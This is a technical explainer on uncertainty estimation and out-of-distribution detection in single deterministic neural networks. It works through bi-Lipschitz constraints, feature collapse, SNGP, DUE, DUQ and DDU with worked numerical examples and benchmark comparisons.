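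One experiment measured this looseness by training networks to fit a line with a sudden jump. A jump is infinitely steep, so a network with an overall limit of L on its steepness should reach that limit. A spectrally normalized network reached 80% of its limit with L = 5, but only 33% with L = 50. BiLipNet, another recent bi-Lipschitz design, dropped from 98% to 7%.

Their own network controls both bounds with two numbers, α and β. It starts from a network G(y) whose single output is a convex function of y, and adds a quadratic term to get F(y) = G(y) + ‖y‖²/(2β). For each input x, it finds the vector y*(x) that maximizes ⟨y, x⟩ − F(y), where the angle brackets denote the dot product, and it outputs

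f(x) = y*(x) + αx

At the maximum, the gradient of F at y* equals x. The quadratic term makes that gradient change by at least 1/β for each unit that y* moves, so y* moves by at most β for each unit of x. Convexity also ensures that the dot product of the change in y* with the change in x is never negative. Adding αx therefore guarantees that f moves by at least α and at most α + β for each unit of x. In the simplest case, G = 0 and the output is (α + β)x. On the line with a jump, this network reached 99.9% of its limit at L = 50.

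Kinoshita and Toyoizumi's network has to solve a small optimization problem in every forward pass, and they estimate that it takes roughly ten times as much computation overall as an ordinary network. When they replaced DUQ's feature extractor and gradient penalty with this network and trained the model on FashionMNIST, a set of small images of clothing, the AUROC rose from 0.862 to 0.896 for detecting handwritten digits and from 0.900 to 0.964 for detecting printed letters.

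However, they set α to 0 in that experiment, so the network had no guaranteed lower bound and the gain can't be due to one. With α = 0.2 on shrunken images, the AUROC for digits barely changed (0.870 to 0.876), while for letters it rose from 0.852 to 0.960. Their DUQ baseline is also weak, since van Amersfoort and colleagues had reported an AUROC of 0.955 for the same clothing and digits with a different feature extractor. In this design too, only the upper bound holds when the features have fewer dimensions than the input.

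### Fewer dimensions always means some collapse

That last limitation applies to every method. Smith and colleagues prove that no map from n dimensions to a smaller number m can be bi-Lipschitz. If one existed, its lower bound would give different inputs different outputs, and its upper bound would make it continuous. Appending n − m zeros to each output would then give a continuous one-to-one map from n-dimensional space into itself. Brouwer's invariance of domain theorem implies that the image of such a map contains a small n-dimensional ball around each of its points. This is impossible here because every output ends in zeros, so the image lies in a flat slice that contains no such ball.

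The Wide ResNet that van Amersfoort and colleagues used turns the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image into 640 features, so it can't be bi-Lipschitz at any setting of c. They acknowledged in 2021 that reducing resolution breaks the condition. Smith and colleagues don't claim the mathematics is new, but they criticize earlier work on these methods for overlooking it.

The theorem covers all possible inputs, including images of pure static. Photographs probably occupy a set with far fewer dimensions, and a map can preserve distances within such a set even if its output has fewer dimensions than its input, much as a gently curved wire can be straightened into a line. Liu and colleagues make a similar argument for trying to preserve distances approximately. But this is less reassuring for OOD detection than for classification, because novel inputs may lie outside the set that the training data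 occupy.

Smith and colleagues also show how to construct inputs that collapse. Near an input x, a smooth network is almost linear:

f(x + t) ≈ f(x) + Jt

where J, the Jacobian, is the matrix of slopes of every feature with respect to every input number. With 3,072 inputs and 640 features, there are at least 2,432 independent directions t for which Jt = 0. These directions make up the null space of J. A step of length ε in one of them changes the features only by an amount proportional to ε². One can then recompute J and take another step in roughly the same direction. After C/ε steps, the input has moved a distance of about C, but the features have changed only in proportion to Cε, which is as small as one likes.

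The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + x₂² shows this with two inputs and one feature. Suppose a point starts at (1, 0), where f = 1. The null space at each point is the direction tangent to the circle through it centered at the origin, and each tangent step of length ε raises f by exactly ε². After 100 steps of 0.01, the point is about 0.96 away from its start and f is 1.01. After 1,000 steps of 0.001, it is about as far away and f is 1.001.

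Computing J for a large network at every step is slow, so the practical version of the search instead draws a random direction, removes the component that would change the distance between the current features and the original ones, and steps along what remains.

### What can survive a loss of resolution

If these networks are not bi-Lipschitz, something else has to explain why they detect OOD inputs as well as they do. Smith and colleagues look for the explanation in image frequencies. Any image is a sum of waves, where the low frequencies carry broad shapes and shading and the high frequencies carry fine texture and sharp edges.

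Convolutional networks usually reduce resolution with strided convolutions, which are equivalent to ordinary convolutions followed by discarding pixels at regular intervals. Keeping every second pixel of the row 1, −1, 1, −1 gives 1, 1, which is also what remains of the constant row 1, 1, 1, 1. This effect, where a fast wave becomes indistinguishable from a slow one, is called aliasing. Blurring the row first avoids aliasing because the fast wave becomes 0, 0, but that is also the result for a blank row. Blurring therefore changes which inputs collapse and makes the collapse easier to reason about, but it doesn't reduce the amount of collapse.

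A network that halves the resolution twice can still represent the lowest quarter of the original frequencies. Two images that differ in those frequencies will remain distinguishable as long as the residual blocks between the downsampling steps do not erase the difference.

A convolution multiplies each frequency by a number and cannot turn one frequency into another. Batch normalization rescales whole channels. Only the ReLU mixes frequencies, by setting some pixels to zero, and this smears the image's spectrum. Smith and colleagues argue that smearing can only drain a band of frequencies that holds more of the difference between two images than any other band of equal width. If low frequencies dominate in this sense and the branch has a Lipschitz constant below 1, they conclude that the branch also shrinks low-frequency differences by some factor a < 1. The reverse triangle inequality then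 gives

‖H f(x) − H f(y)‖ ≥ (1 − a) ‖Hx − Hy‖

where H is a filter that keeps only the low frequencies.

These conditions, as stated, are not quite sufficient. A counterexample uses two rows of four pixels, x = (2, 2, 2, −2) and y = (1, 1, 1, −1.5), and a filter that keeps only the average. Their difference is (1, 1, 1, −0.5). Its zero-frequency component is the sum, 2.5, and the other three components each have size 1.5, so the low frequency dominates. A ReLU sets the last pixel in each row to zero, which changes the difference to (1, 1, 1, 0) and increases its low-frequency component from 2.5 to 3.

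If the branch g applies a ReLU and then multiplies by −5/6, its Lipschitz constant is 5/6. The block then turns x into (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, −2) and y into (⅙, ⅙, ⅙, −1.5). Both average −0.25, so the block has removed their low-frequency difference. The proof has a gap because one step equates the magnitude of a sum of waves with the sum of their magnitudes, even though waves can cancel.

The inequality still holds wherever the branch shrinks low-frequency differences. Smith and colleagues tested directly whether it does, using Wide ResNets they had modified to match their theory. They moved batch normalization out of the branches, because keeping its Lipschitz constant below 1 made training difficult, and replaced the strided convolutions on the skip connections with blurring. The table gives the share of cases that passed in each network's worst block.

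| Training data | Images dominated by low frequencies | Passed, c = 0.9 | Passed, c = 6 | Passed, no spectral normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 80% | 100% | 55% | 60% |
| FashionMNIST | 86% | 100% | 92% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 | 66% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The perfect scores at c = 0.9 may mean little. Smith and colleagues describe the test in two ways, one filtering the branch's output and the other its input. If the input is filtered, any branch with a Lipschitz constant below 1 passes automatically. The results for larger c are more informative. On CIFAR-10, every branch still shrank these differences, even in networks without spectral normalization. On MNIST, the first block often failed. Networks with c above 1 tended to fail early in training and mostly pass by the end, and Smith and colleagues have no theoretical explanation for this.

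The low-frequency condition itself held much less often than the conclusion. Inside the FashionMNIST networks, low frequencies dominated only 18% to 54% of the feature maps, depending on the layer. (These figures describe single images and feature maps, although the theorem concerns differences between two.)

Even where the inequality holds, it guarantees less than the methods need. It multiplies across blocks as the original bound did, so 12 blocks with a = 0.9 again give a factor of 10⁻¹². It does not protect differences in fine texture. A Wide ResNet also ends by averaging each channel over all positions, which leaves only the zero frequency. The test compared images within the same dataset, but feature collapse matters most between a familiar image and a novel one.

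Smith and colleagues then used their search to look for collapsing pairs. They moved CIFAR-10 images a distance of about 4.47 while trying to keep the features from moving. In networks with c = 0.9, the features moved by 0.89 when the changes could have any frequency, and by 0.63 when the search used only low frequencies. Without spectral normalization, the figures were 0.67 and 0.48. So spectral normalization made collapsing pairs harder to find, although the networks without it had higher AUROC against SVHN. But low-frequency changes were the easiest to hide, although the theory predicts that they should be the hardest.

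Smith and colleagues argue that this happens because a difference between inputs can start out mostly low-frequency but not stay that way inside the network. When they inserted a low-pass filter after every residual block to prevent this, the search could no longer find large low-frequency changes to the input that barely changed the features. The filters also made the networks much less accurate.

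## How does a Gaussian process output layer turn distance into uncertainty?

A GP output layer takes the network's features as input. As an input's features move farther from those of the training data, the variance of the predicted value rises and its mean returns to a default, usually zero. In a classifier, both effects lower confidence.

The earlier example of a GP with a single observation, where σ and l equal 1, shows both effects once it includes the mean and some noise. Suppose the observed value is 2, with noise of variance s². For a new input whose features are a distance d away, the kernel value is k = exp(−d²/2), and

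mean = 2k / (1 + s²)

variance = 1 − k² / (1 + s²)

| Distance | Kernel value | Mean, s² = 0 | Variance, s² = 0 | Variance, s² = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.21 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |

Noise makes the observation less informative, so some variance remains even at distance 0. At distance 3 the noise hardly matters because the kernel value is close to zero.

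An exact GP is too slow for large training sets because it has to invert an N × N matrix, where N is the number of training inputs. This takes on the order of N³ operations, or about 10¹⁴ for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. In classification, the posterior also has no closed form, because labels are categories rather than numbers with Gaussian noise.

Two methods approximate the GP in different ways. Liu and colleagues developed the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP). Van Amersfoort and colleagues developed deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE), which is essentially the constrained version of GPDNN from the earlier test on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

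### Random cosines in place of a kernel

SNGP replaces the kernel with a layer of random cosines. The layer multiplies the features h by a random matrix W, adds a random vector b and takes the cosine of each entry:

φ(h) = √(2/D) cos(Wh + b)

The entries of W come from a standard normal distribution and those of b from a uniform distribution between 0 and 2π. W and b stay fixed during training. D is the number of random features, which was 1,024 in Liu and colleagues' image experiments.

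The dot product of φ(h) and φ(h′) approximates the RBF kernel. To see why, take a single row w of W, with its entry b, and apply the identity for a product of cosines:

2 cos(w·h + b) cos(w·h′ + b) = cos(w·(h − h′)) + cos(w·(h + h′) + 2b)

The last term averages to zero over the random b. The other term depends only on the difference between the two feature vectors, and its average over the random w is exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2), which is the RBF kernel.

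Rahimi and Recht proposed this technique in 2007. *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026) derives it from Bochner's theorem, which states that every continuous kernel that depends only on h − h′ is the Fourier transform of a nonnegative density. Drawing w from a different density therefore gives a different kernel.

With 1,024 random features, the estimated kernel value has a typical error of about 0.03. At distance 3, where the true value is 0.01, the estimate could easily be −0.02 or 0.04. The error doesn't shrink at greater distances, because the features are cosines, which keep oscillating.

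The spread of W sets the length scale. *probly* (2026), which describes a software library for uncertainty methods, uses a standard deviation of 1.0 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Those values correspond to length scales of 1 and 20. With one noise-free training point, an input at distance 3 from that point has a variance of 0.9999 when the length scale is 1 and 0.02 when it is 20.

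Liu and colleagues use a length scale of 2 by default and report that performance is not very sensitive to it. They suggest that the network adjusts its features to suit the kernel during training.

### How the layer gets its variance

SNGP computes the logit for each class as φ(h)ᵀβ, where β is a vector of 1,024 trainable weights. This makes the GP a linear model in φ(h). Gradient descent trains β together with the feature extractor, using cross-entropy and a penalty on the size of β that corresponds to a Gaussian prior.

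Training finds one best value of β. The Laplace approximation then estimates how uncertain that value is, by fitting a Gaussian whose spread matches the curvature of the loss at the optimum. If C is the covariance matrix of β, then for two classes and a prior variance of 1,

C⁻¹ = I + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φᵢφᵢᵀ

where the sum runs over the training inputs and pᵢ is the predicted probability for input i. C⁻¹ is the precision matrix. The algorithm starts with the identity matrix, adds one term per training input during the last epoch, and inverts the result once. The variance of a new input's logit is then

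v(x) = φ(x)ᵀ C φ(x)

Each training input raises the precision along its own vector φᵢ. A new input with similar features has a similar vector, so its variance is low.

The factor p(1 − p) also means that training images add little precision when the network classifies them confidently. The factor is 0.25 for a prediction of 50% but only 0.0001 for a prediction of 99.99%. So 5,000 training images (the size of a CIFAR-10 class) classified with 99.99% confidence add about as much precision as two images at 50%. A network that fits its training data very confidently may therefore have high variance even on familiar inputs.

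The features keep changing during the last epoch, so the early terms in the sum are slightly out of date. Liu and colleagues found that freezing the feature extractor for that epoch made no significant difference.

For ImageNet, they replace the sum with a moving average that keeps 99.9% of the old precision matrix at each step and adds 0.1% of the new batch's contribution. This average settles at the contribution of a typical batch, although they describe it as converging to the full sum. The variance therefore no longer shrinks as the training set grows.

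With more than two classes, each class can have its own covariance matrix, as in the 2020 version of the method. For tasks with many classes, the 2022 version uses one shared matrix and takes p to be the highest class probability. This matrix is a lower bound on the class covariances, although Liu and colleagues call it an upper bound. The most probable class always has the largest value of p(1 − p), so the shared matrix has the highest precision and therefore the lowest variance. For example, if the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the values of p(1 − p) are 0.21, 0.16 and 0.09.

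In all these versions, C describes only uncertainty about β. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that SNGP doesn't capture the uncertainty across different solutions training could have reached, which a deep ensemble samples.

### One input from features to probability

The last step combines the mean logit and its variance into a probability. SNGP's default is the mean-field formula:

adjusted logit = mean / √(1 + (π/8)·v)

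Suppose 17 training inputs of class A have exactly the same features, and class B is so far away that its kernel values are zero. At the best β, the logit for class A at that point equals 17 times the remaining error 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability of class A. This gives a logit of 2.01 and p = 0.882. The 17 inputs add 17 × 0.882 × 0.118 = 1.77 to the precision along their shared feature vector, raising it from 1 to 2.77. Ignoring random-feature error, a new input whose kernel value with these inputs is k has a mean logit of 2.01k and a variance of 1 − 0.64k².

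For a new input at distance 1, k is 0.61. The mean is 1.22 and the variance is 0.76, so the formula divides the mean by √(1 + 0.393 × 0.76) = 1.14. The adjusted logit is 1.07, which gives class A a probability of 74%.

The next table repeats the calculation at three distances. To separate the two effects, it also gives the probability with the variance set to zero ("mean only") and with the logit held at 2.01 ("variance only").

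| Distance | Mean logit | Variance | Probability of A | Mean only | Variance only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.01 | 0.36 | 86.8% | 88.2% | 86.8% |
| 1 | 1.22 | 0.76 | 74.4% | 77.2% | 85.3% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 50.5% | 50.6% | 84.6% |

Nearly all the drop in confidence comes from the mean. The variance can't exceed 1 here, so adjusting for it divides the logit by at most 1.18.

In practice the variance can have a larger effect, because Liu and colleagues rescale it by a kernel amplitude, which they choose using held-out familiar data. For CIFAR-10 the amplitude was 20. If the variance far from the data were 20, the formula would divide the logit by 2.98, and the variance alone would lower the probability from 88% to 66%. The mean alone would still lower it to almost 50%.

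The mean also seems to matter a great deal in real networks. Liu and colleagues found that the amplitude had little effect on OOD detection, and they suggest that multiplying every uncertainty score by a constant leaves the ranking unchanged. That is true if the score is the variance itself. But their main tests used the highest class probability, which combines the variance with the logits, so changing the amplitude can change the ranking. The effect may have been small because the mean logits already rank the inputs much as the variance would.

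They also tried a score that depends directly on the size of the logits, the Dempster–Shafer score:

u = K / (K + Σ exp(logit))

With ten classes, the uncertainty score is 0.5 if every logit is zero and 0.0005 if one logit is 10 and the rest are zero. Replacing the highest probability with this score raised SNGP's AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.960 to 0.982. For CIFAR-100 against SVHN, it raised SNGP's AUROC from 0.846 to 0.894. A plain softmax network improved almost as much on the same test, from 0.799 to 0.841, so small logits on novel images aren't unique to GP layers. The score didn't help with near-OOD images. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, SNGP's AUROC changed from 0.905 to 0.903.

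Liu and colleagues also prove that SNGP's prediction approaches equal probabilities for all classes as an input moves away from the data. The proof assumes that the feature extractor preserves distances, but a network that reduces dimensions cannot do this for all inputs. The proof also relies on the RBF kernel falling to zero with distance, but the approximation of that kernel with finitely many cosines does not fall to zero.

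### Where the π/8 comes from

The correct probability is the average of the sigmoid over the Gaussian distribution of the logit. That average has no simple formula, but a rescaled standard normal cumulative distribution function (CDF), Φ, closely approximates the sigmoid, with sigmoid(g) ≈ Φ(√(π/8)·g). The average of Φ(g) over a Gaussian with mean μ and variance v is exactly Φ(μ/√(1 + v)). Replacing the sigmoid with the rescaled Φ, taking the average, and converting back to a sigmoid gives the mean-field formula, sigmoid(μ/√(1 + πv/8)). This formula is very accurate in the two-class case. For a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, it agrees with numerical integration to within half a percentage point.

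With more classes, SNGP applies the formula to every logit and then takes the softmax. If the classes share one variance, the formula divides all the logits by the same number, so the predicted class never changes. The variance then works like temperature scaling with a different temperature for each input.

The alternative is to draw random logits from the Gaussian, take the softmax of each draw and average the results. *probly* uses 100 draws. The draws involve only the output layer, so they need no further passes through the network. Liu and colleagues found that the two approaches performed similarly.

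Sampling takes a lot of computation when there are many classes. To avoid it, Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025), in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, replace the exponential in the softmax with a sigmoid or a normal CDF. They then average each class separately and divide each average by the sum of the averages.

The same shortcut fails with an ordinary softmax whenever the classes share a variance. The average of exp(g) is exp(μ + v/2), so every class gets the same factor exp(v/2). Dividing by the total cancels that factor, so the variance has no effect on the probabilities. The effect of the variance doesn't cancel if a sigmoid or a normal CDF replaces the exponential.

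Mucsányi and colleagues combined their version with SNGP and two other methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and reported better uncertainty estimates than a softmax with sampling. They also bounded the error of their approximation, and the part that comes from treating the sigmoid as a normal CDF doesn't grow with the number of classes.

### DUE and its inducing points

DUE keeps the exact kernel but summarizes the training data with m inducing points, which are artificial inputs in feature space. For each class, the model also learns a Gaussian distribution over the function's values at those points. Predictions for a new input then depend on its distance from the inducing points, and the main computation scales as m²N rather than N³.

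With one inducing point, the variance of a new input is

v = 1 − k² + k²S

where k is the kernel value between the input and the inducing point, and S is the remaining variance of the function at that point. If S is 0.1, the variance is 0.10 at distance 0, 0.67 at distance 1 and 0.9999 at distance 3. More training data can reduce S to zero, but the variance at distance 3 barely changes.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues use m cluster centers found by k-means as the initial inducing points. They pass 1,000 random training inputs through the untrained feature extractor and run k-means on the resulting feature vectors. The algorithm assigns each vector to its nearest center, moves each center to the average of its vectors, and repeats. The initial length scale is the average distance between the 1,000 vectors, so two inputs whose features are that far apart start with a kernel value of exp(−1/2),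 or about 0.61.

Training then adjusts the feature extractor, the inducing points, the distributions over their values and the kernel settings together. The objective is a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood:

Σᵢ E[log p(yᵢ | fᵢ)] − KL(q(u) ‖ p(u))

The first term is larger when the function values f explain the labels better. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far q, the learned distribution over the values u at the inducing points, has moved from the GP prior p. Because this objective is a bound on the quantity that ordinary deep kernel learning maximizes, van Amersfoort and colleagues expect it to encourage feature collapse too. DUE therefore needs the residual connections and spectral normalization described earlier.

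Ten inducing points were enough for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Increasing the number to 1,000 changed accuracy from 95.56% to 95.49% and the average log loss from 0.187 to 0.180. That comparison doesn't include OOD detection. An epoch took 1 minute 47 seconds, versus 1 minute 43 seconds for the same network with a softmax.

To make a prediction, DUE draws 32 samples of the logits and averages their softmax outputs. Its uncertainty score is the entropy of that average. Far from all the inducing points, the mean logit for each class returns to a learned constant, which need not be zero. If the constants for three classes were 1, 0 and 0, the prediction there would be about 58%, 21% and 21% before allowing for the variance.

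### Does SNGP's variance vanish as the data grow?

Van Amersfoort and colleagues mainly object that SNGP's variance shrinks everywhere as the training set grows, including in regions with no data. This happens because SNGP has a fixed number of output weights. Once there is enough data to determine all 1,024 of them precisely, almost no uncertainty about β remains, and every input has a variance near zero.

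In an idealized regression where the N training vectors φᵢ cover all D directions evenly, every input has a variance of 1/(1 + N/D), however far it is from the data. With D = 1,024, that is 0.51 for 1,000 training points and 0.001 for a million. An exact GP's variance doesn't shrink this way far from the data, because the function's values there are almost independent of its values at the data.

To demonstrate the effect, van Amersfoort and colleagues trained both methods on a one-dimensional regression problem with a gap in the data between −3 and 3. With 1,000 training points, SNGP had a wide uncertainty interval in the gap. With a million, its interval was as narrow in the gap as among the data. DUE, with 20 inducing points, had similar uncertainty in the gap in both cases.

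They also describe SNGP as very uncertain with 1,000 points, but part of that uncertainty may come from the settings. They gave SNGP a ridge penalty of 1, which amounts to assuming a noise variance of 1. The actual variance was 0.01, so the assumed noise variance may have been 100 times too large.

The objection is mathematically correct, but an image classifier may be far from the point where it matters. Its features form clusters, so the vectors φᵢ don't cover all directions evenly. The factor p(1 − p) also slows the growth of precision. A million training images classified with 99.9% confidence add only as much precision as about 1,000 regression points. With the moving average that Liu and colleagues use for ImageNet, precision doesn't grow with the size of the training set.

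Liu and colleagues responded in their 2022 paper with a regression problem of the same kind. They compared an exact GP, SNGP's random-feature layer and a GP with inducing points, all with an RBF kernel. Away from the data, the exact GP's mean returned to zero and its variance was high. The random-feature layer behaved similarly, apart from ripples caused by the cosines. The GP with inducing points predicted a negative mean in the gap and at both ends, so they concluded that it didn't return to its prior.

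This reply doesn't answer the objection, because it doesn't test what happens as the data grow. The negative mean also may not be a failure of the approximation. If their inducing-point GP had a learned constant as its prior mean, as DUE does, a negative value far from the data could be that constant. In a footnote, Liu and colleagues claim only that their layer produces a valid distance-aware uncertainty, not that it is better than one with inducing points. They also note that a more modern version of the inducing-point method might fix the problem.

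The image benchmarks don't settle the dispute. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, van Amersfoort and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.958 for DUE and 0.940 for SNGP, and they attribute the difference to DUE's better approximation. Liu and colleagues later reported 0.960 for SNGP on the same pair of datasets. The two SNGP results differ by 0.020, which is more than the 0.018 difference between DUE and SNGP in the first comparison. The experiments also used different limits for spectral normalization (3 for DUE and 6 in Liu and colleagues' SNGP) and different uncertainty scores.

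SNGP has a clearer advantage when there are many classes. DUE fits a separate GP for each class, and Liu and colleagues argue that methods of this kind require too much computation for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. SNGP can use one shared covariance matrix for all classes.

### Doing without the random features or the GP

A simpler option is to apply the Laplace approximation to the last layer of an ordinary network, without random cosines. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) includes this method in a regression benchmark, with and without spectral normalization. The variance has the same form as SNGP's, but φ(x) contains the learned features themselves.

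Unlike cosines, those features can grow without limit. If they grow by a factor of α, the mean output grows by α and the variance by α². That is reasonable in regression but causes trouble in a classifier. If a logit starts with a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, the mean-field formula takes it toward 2/√(π/8) = 3.19 as α increases, so the confidence levels off at 96% when it should fall to 50%.

*Distance-informed Neural Processes* (Venkataramanan and Denzler, 2025) replaces the GP with a neural process, a network that takes a set of labeled examples, called the context, and a new input, and outputs a probability distribution over possible answers. This version maps all the inputs to feature vectors and gives more weight to context examples that are close to the new input. The weight of an example at distance d is proportional to exp(−d/√n), where n is the number of features, and the weights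 add up to 1.

A penalty on each weight matrix encourages the feature extractor to preserve distances. It applies if the matrix's largest singular value is too high or its smallest is too low. Unlike spectral normalization alone, this limits how much a layer can shrink distances, even without residual connections. But when a layer reduces the number of dimensions, the singular values are computed on the smaller side of the matrix, so the penalty doesn't cover the directions that the layer discards completely.

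The test used a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10. It measured how well the method detected CIFAR-100 images by the area under the precision–recall curve, where 100 is perfect.

| Model | Precision–recall area | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VGG-16 | 81.0 | 92.1% |
| Neural process, no distance penalty | 87.9 | 92.1% |
| Neural process, spectral normalization | 89.7 | 91.4% |
| Neural process, penalty on both singular values | 90.6 | 92.0% |

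Most of the improvement over the ordinary network occurred even without a distance penalty. The full method took 6.7 milliseconds per image, compared with 3.5 for the ordinary network. The main comparisons were with other neural processes and didn't include SNGP or DUE.

Venkataramanan and Denzler acknowledge that their model is sometimes overconfident, which they attribute to the distance penalty being only approximate. The weights may also contribute, because they add up to 1 and so can't all approach zero when the context is fixed. Venkataramanan and Denzler argue that the weights do all approach zero for an input far from the context, so that the model falls back on an uninformative prior. But with one feature, two context examples at distances 1 and 2 from the input get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and moving the input 100 units farther from both leaves the weights unchanged.

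## How do class-centroid and feature-density methods score a new input?

DUQ, the model with the two-sided gradient penalty, is a simpler alternative to a GP. It measures the distance from a new input's features to the nearest class center, or centroid. Van Amersfoort and colleagues based it on RBF networks, a design from the 1990s. Researchers had mostly abandoned these networks because the centroids were unstable during training and the gradients shrank toward zero.

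DUQ replaces the softmax layer with a weight matrix W_c and a centroid e_c for each class c. The matrix turns the features f(x) into n numbers, and the score for the class is

K_c = exp(−‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²))

The score is 1 at the centroid and falls toward 0 with distance. DUQ predicts the class with the highest score. Its uncertainty is the distance to the nearest centroid, which *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) writes as 1 minus the highest score.

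Van Amersfoort and colleagues chose the length scale σ that gave the best validation accuracy, which was 0.1 for CIFAR-10. Let D be the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the n numbers and the centroid's. With σ = 0.1, the score falls from 0.61 at D = 0.1 to 0.14 at D = 0.2 and 0.01 at D = 0.3.

Unlike softmax probabilities, these scores don't have to add up to one, so a flower shown to the apple-leaf classifier could score close to zero for all five leaf classes.

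The loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

L = −Σ_c [y_c log K_c + (1 − y_c) log(1 − K_c)]

where y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. If the correct class scores 0.9 and the only other class scores 0.2, the loss is 0.11 + 0.22 = 0.33. For the correct class, −log K_c equals D²/(2σ²). Its gradient grows with distance, so training can still pull in an image that starts far from its centroid.

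Gradient descent trains the feature extractor and the weight matrices, but not the centroids. Each centroid is a running average of its class, updated after every batch:

N_c ← γN_c + (1 − γ) · (number of class-c images in the batch)

m_c ← γm_c + (1 − γ) · (sum of W_c f(x) over those images)

e_c = m_c / N_c

With γ between 0.99 and 0.999, the average covers roughly the last 100 to 1,000 batches. The loss also pushes images away from the centroids of other classes, which would make the centroids drift outward forever without weight decay.

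Without the gradient penalty, DUQ matched the 92.4% accuracy of a softmax network on FashionMNIST but was about 25% slower at test time. In the CIFAR-10 model, most CIFAR-10 images had a top score close to 1, while the scores of house-number images from SVHN were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so some of them still landed near a centroid.

### Ambiguous and novel inputs get the same DUQ score

DUQ's uncertainty depends only on the highest class score, so an ambiguous input and a novel one can get the same value. If an input belongs to class A half the time and class B half the time, DUQ's loss is lowest when both classes score 0.5, which gives an uncertainty of 0.5. A novel input that scores 0.5 for A and almost 0 for B has the same uncertainty. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledged that they had no formal way to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, and *probly* likewise treats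 DUQ's score as total uncertainty. Mukhoti and colleagues add that if the centroids are far apart, an ambiguous input between them can look as far from both as a novel one.

### Why DUQ failed on CIFAR-100

Mukhoti and colleagues left DUQ out of their CIFAR-100 comparison because its training did not converge. Postels and colleagues had the same problem on CIFAR-100 and in semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. They attribute it to the centroids, which become very noisy with 100 classes and only 600 images per class (500 of them for training).

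The running averages make this explanation plausible. A batch of 128 images contains about 13 images per class for CIFAR-10 but only 1.3 for CIFAR-100, and about 28% of CIFAR-100 batches would contain no images from a given class. *CertainNet* (2021), which adapts DUQ to object detection, describes a related problem in which unbalanced classes make the centroid updates vary in size, hindering convergence.

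Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues (2022), in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, blame the gradient penalty instead. They trained DUQ on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet after replacing the penalty with spectral normalization. But they also started from a pretrained feature extractor and tuned the settings carefully, so this doesn't show that the penalty was the cause. The results were still unstable. Against SVHN, the CIFAR-100 model had an average AUROC of 0.887 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.063.

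DUQ's loss needs classes, so the method also cannot extend to regression, as van Amersfoort and colleagues noted in 2021.

### DDU and its two scores

Mukhoti and colleagues developed deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), which scores epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately. It starts with a softmax network that has residual connections and spectral normalization, trained with the usual cross-entropy loss.

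DDU makes two small changes to the network so that it discards less of its input. Where a standard ResNet halves the resolution, its skip connection keeps only one pixel from each 2 × 2 patch, while DDU averages all four. DDU also uses leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative numbers by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero.

After training, one pass through the training set gives each class's share of the data π_c, its mean feature vector μ_c and its covariance matrix Σ_c. These define one Gaussian per class, and the density of a new feature vector z is

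q(z) = Σ_c π_c N(z; μ_c, Σ_c)

Low density means high epistemic uncertainty, so DDU treats the input as OOD and disregards the softmax output. If the density is high, the entropy of the softmax output measures aleatoric uncertainty. Mukhoti and colleagues set the thresholds using only training data, so the method needs no OOD examples.

An example with two equally common classes and two features shows how the scores work. Class A is centered at (−2, 0) and class B at (2, 0), each with a variance of 1 in every direction. The softmax layer has learned the correct class probabilities, which depend only on the first feature.

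| Input | Features | Density | Softmax entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear example of B | (2, 0) | 0.08 | 0.003 |
| Ambiguous | (0, 0) | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| Novel | (2, 6) | 10⁻⁹ | 0.003 |
| Novel | (0, 6) | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.69 |

About 1% of training inputs would have a density below 0.0008. With that value as the threshold, DDU classifies the ambiguous input as familiar and flags both novel ones. Entropy alone would rank the ambiguous input as far more uncertain than the novel input at (2, 6).

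Mukhoti and colleagues prove that this kind of wrong ranking must occur in some networks whenever an ensemble's disagreement identifies the novel input. Suppose an ensemble has two members. On an ambiguous input, both give 50% to each class. On a novel input, one gives 100% to class A and the other gives 100% to class B. The averaged prediction is 50% for each class in both cases, but each member's own entropy is 0.69 on the ambiguous input and 0 on the novel one. Judged by either network's entropy alone, the novel input would therefore appear less uncertain.

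DDU keeps both the Gaussians and the softmax layer, although the Gaussians could also supply class probabilities. Mukhoti and colleagues show that the Gaussians that best describe the features are generally not the ones that give the best-calibrated probabilities.

### The Dirty-MNIST experiment

Standard image collections contain few ambiguous examples, so a score that fails to separate ambiguous inputs from novel ones can still do well on them. Mukhoti and colleagues built Dirty-MNIST to expose this failure. They used a generative model to blend pairs of handwritten digits, then drew labels for each blend from the predictions of an ensemble. An image halfway between a 3 and an 8 might get either label. Half of Dirty-MNIST's 120,000 training images are blends and half are ordinary digits.

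They trained three networks on it and tested how well each score separated its test images from FashionMNIST's pictures of clothing:

| Network | AUROC, softmax entropy | AUROC, feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.842 | 0.714 |
| VGG-16 | 0.840 | 0.890 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalization | 0.830 | 0.999 |

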